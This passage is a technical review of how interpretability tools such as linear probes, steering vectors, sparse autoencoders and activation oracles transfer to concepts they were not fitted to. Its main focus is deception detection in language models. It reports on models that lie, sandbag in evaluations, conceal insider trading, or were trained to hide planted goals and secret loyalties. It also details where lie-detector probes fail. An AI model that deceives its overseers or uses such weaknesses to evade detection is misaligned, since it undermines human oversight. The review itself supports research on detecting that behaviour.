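# Testing interpretability and steering tools on concepts they were never fitted to

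## The tools, and three ways a test can be new

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, much of the practical work is building tools that read or change a model's internal state. One tool might flag that a model is lying, and another might make a model answer in French. Researchers build each tool from a limited set of examples and then use it on other material. They have to test whether it still works there, because a good score on familiar material does not show that it will.

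### Activations, concepts and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a fixed-length list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, the list has 8,192 entries, so each activation is a point in an 8,192-dimensional space, called the model's representation space at that layer.

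A concept is any property that a text or a model's state can have, such as "written in French" or "deceptive". People specify a concept by describing it in words or by collecting examples that have it and examples that don't.

Most of the tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in representation space, so moving an activation along a concept's direction makes that concept more or less present. The classic example is that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak form (some are). The strong form is false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak form still stands, but under it,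 evidence that one concept has a direction is no evidence that another does.

Small changes in how a concept is defined can greatly affect test results. Linear probes fitted to a model that plays the board game Othello could tell black stones from white only 62–75% of the time, but could tell "my stone" from "your stone" 99% of the time. Word vectors showed a similar gap a decade ago. GloVe, a well-known set, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a benchmark with a wider range of relations.

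This means that a tool that works on one concept has to be tested again on the next, but linear tools can still be useful. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering needs only approximate linear structure that is stable enough to work with.

### What each tool takes in and gives out

A probe takes an activation and outputs a score for one concept. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability: score = sigmoid(*w* · *h*). Fitting means adjusting the weights *w* until the scores match the labels on a set of examples. Since *w* has one entry for each entry of *h*, it is a direction in representation space. Difference-in-means finds a direction with less computation. It averages the activations of examples with the concept and subtracts the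 average of those without it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of tools on lists of 500 concepts and found that difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting them.

A steering vector *w* can come from the same arithmetic, but we use it to shift an activation *h* to *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. The model continues computing from the shifted activation, and if the steering works, the concept appears in the text it generates.

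Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without specifying any concept. An SAE takes in an activation and outputs a strength for each entry in a large learned dictionary, with nearly all strengths equal to zero. Each entry has a direction, and adding up the directions of the few active entries, each multiplied by its strength, approximately rebuilds the activation. The SAE is trained only to rebuild activations accurately and to use few entries. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate an entry and writes a label for it. An SAE feature is one such entry, with its direction and its strength on each input. One can read its strength to use it as a probe, or add its direction to activations to use it as a steering vector.

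A learned editor is a trained map that changes activations. Some editors work for a single concept, while others accept a description of any concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor of the second kind. Its network takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", along with the model's activations on the user's request, and produces a steering vector for that instruction and request. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, an editor that moves the activation in several small steps (three in the main experiments) and recomputes the direction at each one. If the direction never changes, the steps add up to an ordinary steering vector.

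Finally, an activation verbalizer is a language model that takes activations where it would normally take words, and outputs text. The activation oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also take a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and answer it. A natural language autoencoder takes no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

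### New inputs, new settings, new concepts

Suppose a team wants a deception detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this as a method that predicts when a model is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The team fits a probe on labelled examples and now has to test it, which it could do in three quite different ways.

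A new-input test holds back some of the labelled examples and scores the probe on those. The sentences are new, but the concept and the kind of sentence are the same. Probes usually do very well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, and each scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

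The team could also run a new-setting test, which keeps the concept but changes the surroundings. Researchers call this change a distribution shift. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses a typical design. It fits the probe on role-played lies, then tests it on a model that hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. Probes sometimes do very well on such tests. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

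They can also go badly for reasons that the new-input score doesn't reveal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. Several existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC around 0.9. But the true answers had all come with the assistant's instructions and the false ones with a character's, so a probe could do well just by detecting which instructions were present. When the researchers put both answers after the same character's instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while another's barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

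The last option is a new-concept test, which uses a property that played no part in the fitting. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth generally carried over well from one type of truth to another, such as from facts about the world to facts about fictional worlds. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

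The line between a new concept and an old concept in a new setting is blurry, and the word "generalization" often refers to both. A workable rule is to check whether the instructions for labelling the old examples can also be used to label the new ones. When a lie is translated from English into Russian, the same instructions still work, so only the setting is new. They don't work for sycophantic lying. A fact-checker with an answer key could label the factual statements, but the sycophancy label depends on what the model answered before the user gave an opinion. By this rule, sycophantic lying is a held-out concept, though it is closely related to ordinary lying.

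Ying and colleagues also fitted one probe on all their domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probes. So one direction does work across the domains, but fitting the narrower probes had not produced it. However, the good score on sycophancy is a held-in score, because the fitting examples now included sycophantic lies.

### What "never fitted to" means for each tool

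A probe or steering vector is fitted to one concept, so testing it on an unrelated concept makes no sense. For example, nobody expects a probe for French text to detect lies. The useful question is whether a probe or vector transfers to a related concept or to another variety of the same one.

To see what transfer requires, let *w* be the direction of a probe for concept A, and let *d* be the difference between the average activations of examples with and without concept B. The probe's average raw score differs between the two groups by *w* · *d*. If the two directions are perpendicular, that difference is zero, and the probe doesn't distinguish the groups on average. Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. We should therefore expect a probe not to transfer by default, and if it does, the two concepts share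 some component.

Steering vectors face the same problem, and their fitting data can add to it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) explain in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that other properties that tend to accompany the concept in the examples can contaminate the direction. The vector may then include properties that the next concept does not share.

An SAE has no concept list, so nothing can be held out in the ordinary sense. The test is whether its dictionary contains the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that SAE features can leave unpredictable gaps in their coverage of the representation space or of a list of concepts. Finding these gaps requires a list of concepts from another source. Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of the SAEs they were testing. That was a reasonable way to get thousands of varied concepts, and it makes the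 SAEs' weak results more striking, since each concept had at least a nominal entry in the dictionary. However, it also means the benchmark can't be used to find which concepts the dictionary lacks.

Editors that accept descriptions are much easier to test, because any new description is a valid input. They are still rare. Jin and colleagues list twelve steering methods or families, of which only their own and HyperSteer can handle a new concept without refitting.

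Verbalizers fall on both sides. An activation oracle accepts any question, so researchers can ask it about things absent from its training. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs only on activations from unmodified models, using a few kinds of task such as classifying text or predicting nearby words. They then applied it to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text. A natural language autoencoder is closer to an SAE. Its main training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to pick a concept they know is present and check whether the description mentions it.

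### The held-in score, the held-out score and the gap

With a tool that accepts descriptions, the bookkeeping is simple. Split the concepts into those used in fitting (held-in) and those kept out of it (held-out). For each concept *c*, run the tool on several new inputs and average the results to get *s*(*c*). Then:

- held-in score = the average of *s*(*c*) over the held-in concepts
- held-out score = the average of *s*(*c*) over the held-out concepts
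- gap = held-in score − held-out score

Each probe serves one concept, so applying the same idea to probes means fitting one probe per concept and testing every probe on every concept. In the resulting grid, the held-in score is the average of the diagonal, and the held-out score is the average of the other cells. An SAE has no held-in list, so the closest equivalent is its score on a list of concepts that someone drew up without looking at the dictionary.

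Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on 500 held-in and 500 held-out concepts, always with new requests. A language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on held-in concepts and 0.608 on held-out concepts, a gap of 0.134. FLAS scored 1.025 and 1.015, a gap of 0.010.

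The two lists may not be equally hard. Prompting, which asks the model in words to express the concept, has no fitted component, and it scored 0.731 on the held-in list and 0.762 on the held-out one, so the held-out concepts look slightly easier. Correcting for that would raise the gaps to about 0.165 for HyperSteer and 0.041 for FLAS. The correction is rough, since concepts that are easy for prompting need not be easy for an editor. The gap is also more informative alongside both scores, because a tool that fails on both lists has no gap either.

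We average over concepts because collecting more inputs doesn't help if they all belong to held-in concepts. A million such inputs would give a precise held-in score but no information about the held-out score. Mixing inputs from both kinds of concept hides poor performance on the held-out ones. For example, if a detector is right on 95% of inputs from held-in concepts and 55% from held-out ones, and nine in ten inputs are from held-in concepts, its overall accuracy is still 91%.

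The number of concepts also limits the precision of the held-out score. With *K* held-out concepts and *n* inputs for each, the variance of the score is roughly *B*/*K* + *V*/(*Kn*), where *B* is the variance between concepts and *V* is the variance between inputs within a concept. More inputs per concept shrink only the second term. Ten thousand examples of sycophantic lying provide a lot of information about that concept, but they count as only one observation for predicting how a tool will perform on a new concept.

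Jin and colleagues properly compute their confidence interval by resampling whole concepts. It runs from 0.968 to 1.060 around the held-out score of 1.015, so gaps of 0.010 and 0.041 are both within the noise. Deciding how to split the concepts is harder, because a "new" concept may be nearly the same as an old one.

### Looking for something nobody has labelled

This matters in practice because people cannot always plan for the concepts they will need these tools to handle. The clearest case is alignment auditing, where an auditor investigates an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually without knowing what that behaviour is.

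Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a test bed for this. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then chats with a model, uses whatever extra tool the researchers provide, and makes ten guesses about the behaviour. It could not bring a probe for secret loyalties, because it would have to suspect secret loyalties first. It can use tools that need no prior guess, such as SAE features or an activation oracle, or a tool for some broader concept that might help. One tool of the broader kind, steering the models with a vector for honesty, lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3% of runs, from 35.5% with chat alone. This is not clean evidence about transfer, because the investigator often made poor use of tools that worked well on their own.

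Real audits can involve concepts that anyone is unlikely to have fitted a probe for in advance. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

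Testing is even harder for deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and a model with a trained-in bad habit may have no intention at all. Without clear examples of strategic deception, researchers cannot directly measure how well a detector performs on the case that matters most. They can instead hold out concepts that people can label and measure how much worse the tool performs on them.

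## Probes: from one variety of a concept to another

Much of the research on whether probes transfer between varieties of a concept is about deception. There are many kinds of lies, and nobody can collect examples of all of them in advance.

### Fitting a probe, and the cues that come along

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. With *y* = 1 for a deceptive response and *y* = 0 for an honest one, it models the probability of deception as

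P(*y* = 1 | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Fitting picks the direction *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *p* is the probe's probability for each of the *N* examples. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and the λ term keeps the weights small. A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It sets

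*w* = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest),

where each μ is the average activation of a group, and then applies a threshold to *w* · *h*.

Deception enters these formulas only as a label, so anything else that differs between the two groups can end up in *w*. A small model shows what happens next. Let *s* be +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and let *t* be +1 when some cue is present, such as a role-play instruction, and −1 when it is absent. Suppose activations have the form *h* = *s***a** + *t***c** + noise, with **a** and **c** perpendicular. If every lie in the fitting data has the cue and no honest answer does, then *t* = *s* throughout, and the difference of means is 2(**a** + **c**). How far lies then outscore honest answers depends on the test data:

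- cue still goes with lying: 4(‖**a**‖² + ‖**c**‖²)
- cue the same for everyone: 4‖**a**‖²
- cue goes with honesty: 4(‖**a**‖² − ‖**c**‖²)

In the last case, the margin is negative whenever the cue is stronger than the concept, so the probe ranks honest answers above lies. AUROCs far below 0.5, which are common in this literature, can arise this way. Logistic regression does not prevent the problem, because many directions fit the training set when there are fewer examples than dimensions (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Lies*).

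### Controls, from random labels to fixed wording

Hewitt and Liang proposed an early check in 2019, when most probing looked for grammar. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and fitted the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can only do well on this control task by memorising which word got which label. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task "selectivity". If selectivity is low, this kind of probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

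Control tasks can detect memorisation but not a probe's reliance on a cue correlated with the concept. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the cue and the concept, so a probe that only detects role-play instructions would still look selective. To detect that reliance, researchers have to separate the cue from the concept.

Al Zami and colleagues checked how much of a probe's score could come from wording alone. One of their test sets comes from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies produced by open models. In this set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has elsewhere shown it can answer. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, whereas most of the honest answers claimed knowledge. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge therefore got an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A standard probe got 0.936,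 only slightly higher. When the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779.

They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same data. The middle 95% of these scored up to 0.733 on the identical replies, so the probe's 0.779 reflects some signal there, though the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, which could provide another cue. On the full dataset the random directions reached 0.926, because deceptive and honest replies differ so much in wording that even a random direction can separate them very well.

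von Klinski and colleagues go further and set the cue against the concept. In their compliance test, the model receives a sum to solve and a formatting instruction. The correct answer breaks the format and the wrong answer follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.40, some of them below 0.10. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers mostly the wrong way round on the researchers' main role-play data, so it is no success either. These probes had apparently picked up "the model is not doing what it was told" along with "the model is lying".

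### One probe for deception, or sixteen

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much a deception probe gains from specialising. They used a common kind of probe called an instruction-pair probe. A system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the researchers then force it to state a fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The statement is the same under both prompts, and the probe learns to tell which prompt came before it. The researchers drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the statement's truth or falsehood.

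Natarajan and colleagues first fitted 2,000 such probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, prompts explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statement. That is plausible, but the two classes differ only in their prompts, so changing the prompts changes what the probe is fitted to detect. Prompts would have a dominant effect whether the probe detected intent or merely the wording of the instruction.

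The researchers next wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception from a psychological taxonomy, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets. A generic honest-or-deceptive probe averaged 0.689. The best single alternative, which they chose on a small validation set, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the generic probe. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

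The larger gain is partly an artefact of choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, since the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high. Two follow-up checks suggest that some of the gain is real. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception. On these sets, the probe for the matching type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three probes in only 8.

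Fewer than sixteen directions seem to be enough to cover sixteen types of deception. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeits.

The largest improvement was on a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know. The generic probe scored 0.374 there, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers an awkward question about the 737 MAX, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie, which is the compliance cue again. Part of what looks like a distinct type of deception may therefore be the same lying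 with that cue reversed.

### Kinds of lie, and lies without instructions

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the type of lie in the fitting data. Their examples were fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in short dialogues, and they tested on four datasets from Liars' Bench with the model Mistral Small 3.1. No type was best everywhere, and fitting on all three types together was never the best choice for any dataset. (Switching from raw activations to SAE features, the subject of the next section, made little difference.)

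The most striking scores were on false denials of hazardous knowledge, where five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe fitted on half of that dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial. But the low scores could also be due to chance. On this kind of data, random directions reach 0.926 for Llama, and flipping such a direction gives about 0.07. The figures may differ for Mistral, but if they are similar, a random direction could score 0.12. The 0.95 is also less impressive because wording alone gives 0.916.

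Most data for fitting deception probes consist of lies that researchers told the model to tell, while the lies that matter in deployment come without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The "spontaneous" scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and another language model judged whether it had done so. Probes fitted on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.980 on instructed ones. Probes fitted on instructed lies reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous ones, only about four points below the 0.934 of a probe fitted on spontaneous lies.

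Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the type of lie. After being fitted on instructed examples, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest answers.

Luikham also compared the difference-of-means directions for the two settings. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random directions, so they share a substantial component. However, the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer, because it counts every dimension equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

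cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂).

Across the pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It requires a probe fitted on the target variety, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one on an unlabelled variety.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a Llama-3.3-70B probe on each of six datasets and tested each probe on all six. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than chance. Probes for other concepts can lose as much even when only the setting changes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored 0.885–0.996 on familiar data and 0.20–0.28 lower on a different set of conversations. Other researchers had reached about 0.96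 on that second set with a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, so the drop may be smaller in larger models.

AUROC can also overstate how well a probe would work as a detector, because it measures ranking, while a detector needs a threshold. The probe that scored 0.936 on false denials caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) instead set the threshold to catch a fixed share of lies, using probes to decide which responses a careful but expensive labeller should check during training. When the probe came from a different dataset, false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

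### Perfect transfer under a shared template

The results in *Rift* look much stronger than these. *Rift* collected honest and deceptive answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to 12 questions each on geography, science and history. A probe fitted on lies about any one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers.

As the paper explains, these transfer scores may mean less than they appear to, because the probe may have learned to recognise a prompt template. Every lie came from the same role-play template, which opened by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A text search for "fiction game" would also score 1.000 on every transfer. The probe did almost as well at every layer, scoring no lower than 0.965 on the transfer from geography to science, and a surface feature of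 the prompt could easily produce that pattern.

The test changes only the setting, because the instructions for labelling a lie are the same for the fitting data, "geography", and the test data, "history". The different names make it look like concept transfer. It is a weak test even of a new setting, because the factor most likely to mislead the probe stayed the same. Natarajan and colleagues' figures also suggest that a new subject is an easy change, since the set of facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in their probes' scores.

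A better test changes the template. *Rift* also does this, adding a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes fitted on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. These scores are well above chance, so the probes had learned more than the template. But both formats tell the model to mislead someone, so the probes could still be relying on the instruction to deceive. Prompt length may also matter. When the honest prompts were padded to match the longer deceptive ones, transfer between two of the model families held up, but transfers involving the third, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3, so that result is unresolved.

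### Several concepts, or one that the probes missed

The failures may mean that "deception" is several concepts that have little in common inside the model, each needing its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues favour this view and advise developers to choose probes for the specific threats they face. Alternatively, the model may represent something common to all lies, which the probes miss because their fitting data contain easier cues.

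*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides some of the best evidence for a missed common concept. The researchers fitted probes on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B. They broke the activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and then fitted the probe on only a few of these. The weights always came from the role-played lies, but the researchers chose the components in two ways. A greedy search added whichever component most improved the score on the target data, and stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. In the other method, a language model read the texts that most and least activated each component and judged whether the contrast was likely to generalise. This method used no target data and kept 19 components.

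| Probe | Concealed insider trading (AUROC) | Deliberate underperformance (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on role-played lies, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Same, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Same, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

So the role-played lies contained nearly everything needed to detect the other two behaviours, but the ordinary probe relied mostly on other components. Keeping only the components it relied on most gave no better transfer than using the full activations. However, the greedy search used target labels, and it chose largely different components for each target, with only five appearing in more than one selection. The result therefore shows that role-played lies share something with each target, but not that all lies share one thing.

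Von Klinski and colleagues took simple true and false statements and added questions where the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so that compliance now went with falsehood. A linear probe fitted to this data scored 1.000 on the compliance test, as expected, since they designed the data for that purpose. The stronger evidence is its score of 0.976 on the false claims of flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters, with true and false answers placed after the same character's instructions. The best earlier probe scored 0.901. Removing the compliance cue therefore revealed a broader direction, but other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on all the researchers' tests for specific cues but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

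Ying and colleagues' pooled probe worked on every kind of lie in its fitting data, but a probe could do this even if those kinds of lie had no concept in common. Suppose *k* varieties of deception have difference vectors **d**₁, …, **d**ₖ that all have length 1 and are all perpendicular, so they share nothing. The sum *w* = **d**₁ + … + **d**ₖ still satisfies *w* · **d**ᵢ = 1 for every *i*. The noise along *w* grows by a factor of √*k*, which is tolerable for ten varieties that are each easy to separate. However, *w* would not detect an eleventh variety perpendicular to the other ten. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be such a combination. They found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along it made the model slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while most of the domain-specific directions helped.

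The important test of a pooled probe is how it performs on a variety that was left out. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on their six datasets. Fitting on five and testing on the sixth gave an average of 0.850, compared with 0.732 for fitting on one. Leaving out the troublesome false denials raised the average to 0.915. Perpendicular concepts would not produce these held-out gains.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They fitted probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell from the transcript or common knowledge whether the model's last statement is false, for example because it contradicts an earlier tool result. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the transcript, such as a model denying a hidden goal that other researchers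 had trained into it. These cases count as a new concept under this report's rule because the labelling instructions for the fitting data can't settle them. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. Further checks, including the answers of activation oracles, suggested that the last model may not have believed it had the goal.

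The strongest of these probes, however, was a small transformer reading many layers and tokens, and the researchers appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" before scoring. The model's preference between admitting and denying the lie did about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 over the eight models against 0.908. The result shows that the model has usable information about whether it is lying, but the added question may account for much of the probe's performance.

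This evidence favours a common component, obscured by narrow fitting data, for outright false statements, but the case is weaker for omissions and sycophancy. Ying and colleagues found that the distance between varieties also depends on the model's training. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which had been trained as an assistant. A common component could therefore be much weaker in one version of a model than in another.

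To test whether all varieties of lie share one concept or there are several, researchers could fit probes on one variety, then two, then three and so on, always testing on the varieties left out. They would need to balance instructions, wording and length between lies and honest answers throughout. If there is one shared concept, the score on every held-out variety should rise until it nears the score of a probe fitted on that variety. If there are several, the scores on some varieties should level off well below that, however many unrelated varieties are added to the fitting data, and improve only when a closely related variety is added.

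## Sparse autoencoders on real models: missing concepts and features that do not transfer

Nobody chooses an SAE's concepts in advance, so SAEs might avoid the trouble that narrow fitting data caused for deception probes. Ideally, an SAE would learn a feature for everything the model represents, and an auditor could look up an unfamiliar concept in its dictionary. In practice, the dictionary may lack the concept, or the usual search may miss a suitable feature.

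### What the loss rewards

The best-known large SAEs are the ones that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. For each activation *h*, the encoder computes a strength for every feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ(*h*) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths, the features' directions **d**ᵢ and a constant vector **c**:

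*ĥ* = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ(*h*) **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average over tokens of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*h*) ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Without the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, training could shrink the second term by making strengths tiny and directions long instead of setting strengths to zero. Later designs enforce sparsity differently but still minimise the squared error. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the *k* largest strengths.

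Because the loss contains only errors and strengths, a dictionary of limited size will favour common concepts and large components, even if an auditor cares most about something rare and small. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction *p* of tokens, where it adds a component of length *a* to the activation, perpendicular to everything in the dictionary. Without a feature for the concept, the loss on each of those tokens includes *a*². With a feature of unit length, the best strength is *a* − λ/2 (if *a* is larger than λ/2), which lowers the average loss by *p*(*a* − λ/2)². When λ is small, a concept that is 10,000 times rarer needs a component 100 times longer to lower the loss as much.

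Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives this for an isolated feature. The update to the feature's direction is averaged over all inputs, so it is proportional to the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. A rarer feature therefore gets a smaller correction for the same error.

Size can matter even more than frequency. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, because a few dimensions take enormous values at a few tokens. Their SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, usually with several dozen features that differed from one training run to the next. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in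 the other directions. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested directly for missing concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five strongest features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept or part of it. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, with about 34 million features.

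They then checked how presence depends on frequency, using 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a feature and rarely mentioned ones did not. For all three dictionaries in the study, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below

1 / (number of live features).

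A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, though some may just have been too rare to appear in a sample of that size. The remaining 12 million or so live features put the threshold at roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

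Some of the extra features in larger dictionaries represent concepts that smaller dictionaries already cover. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Other additions were new, such as a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a feature because the SAE saw it too rarely or because the model never learned it well. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's data. They took an existing SAE for Gemma-2b and trained it further, either on general web text or on 13.9 million tokens from that text that a search tool had picked for their similarity to physics papers. They then checked whether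 each token in a set of physics papers was among the ten output tokens that some feature most promotes. At the same sparsity, the SAE trained on physics data covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one trained on general text. So the SAE's own data matter, at least for features tied to particular words, and the model contained information that the general SAE missed.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Instead of the average loss over *N* examples, they minimised

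(1/*t*) log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(*t* *L*ⱼ)],

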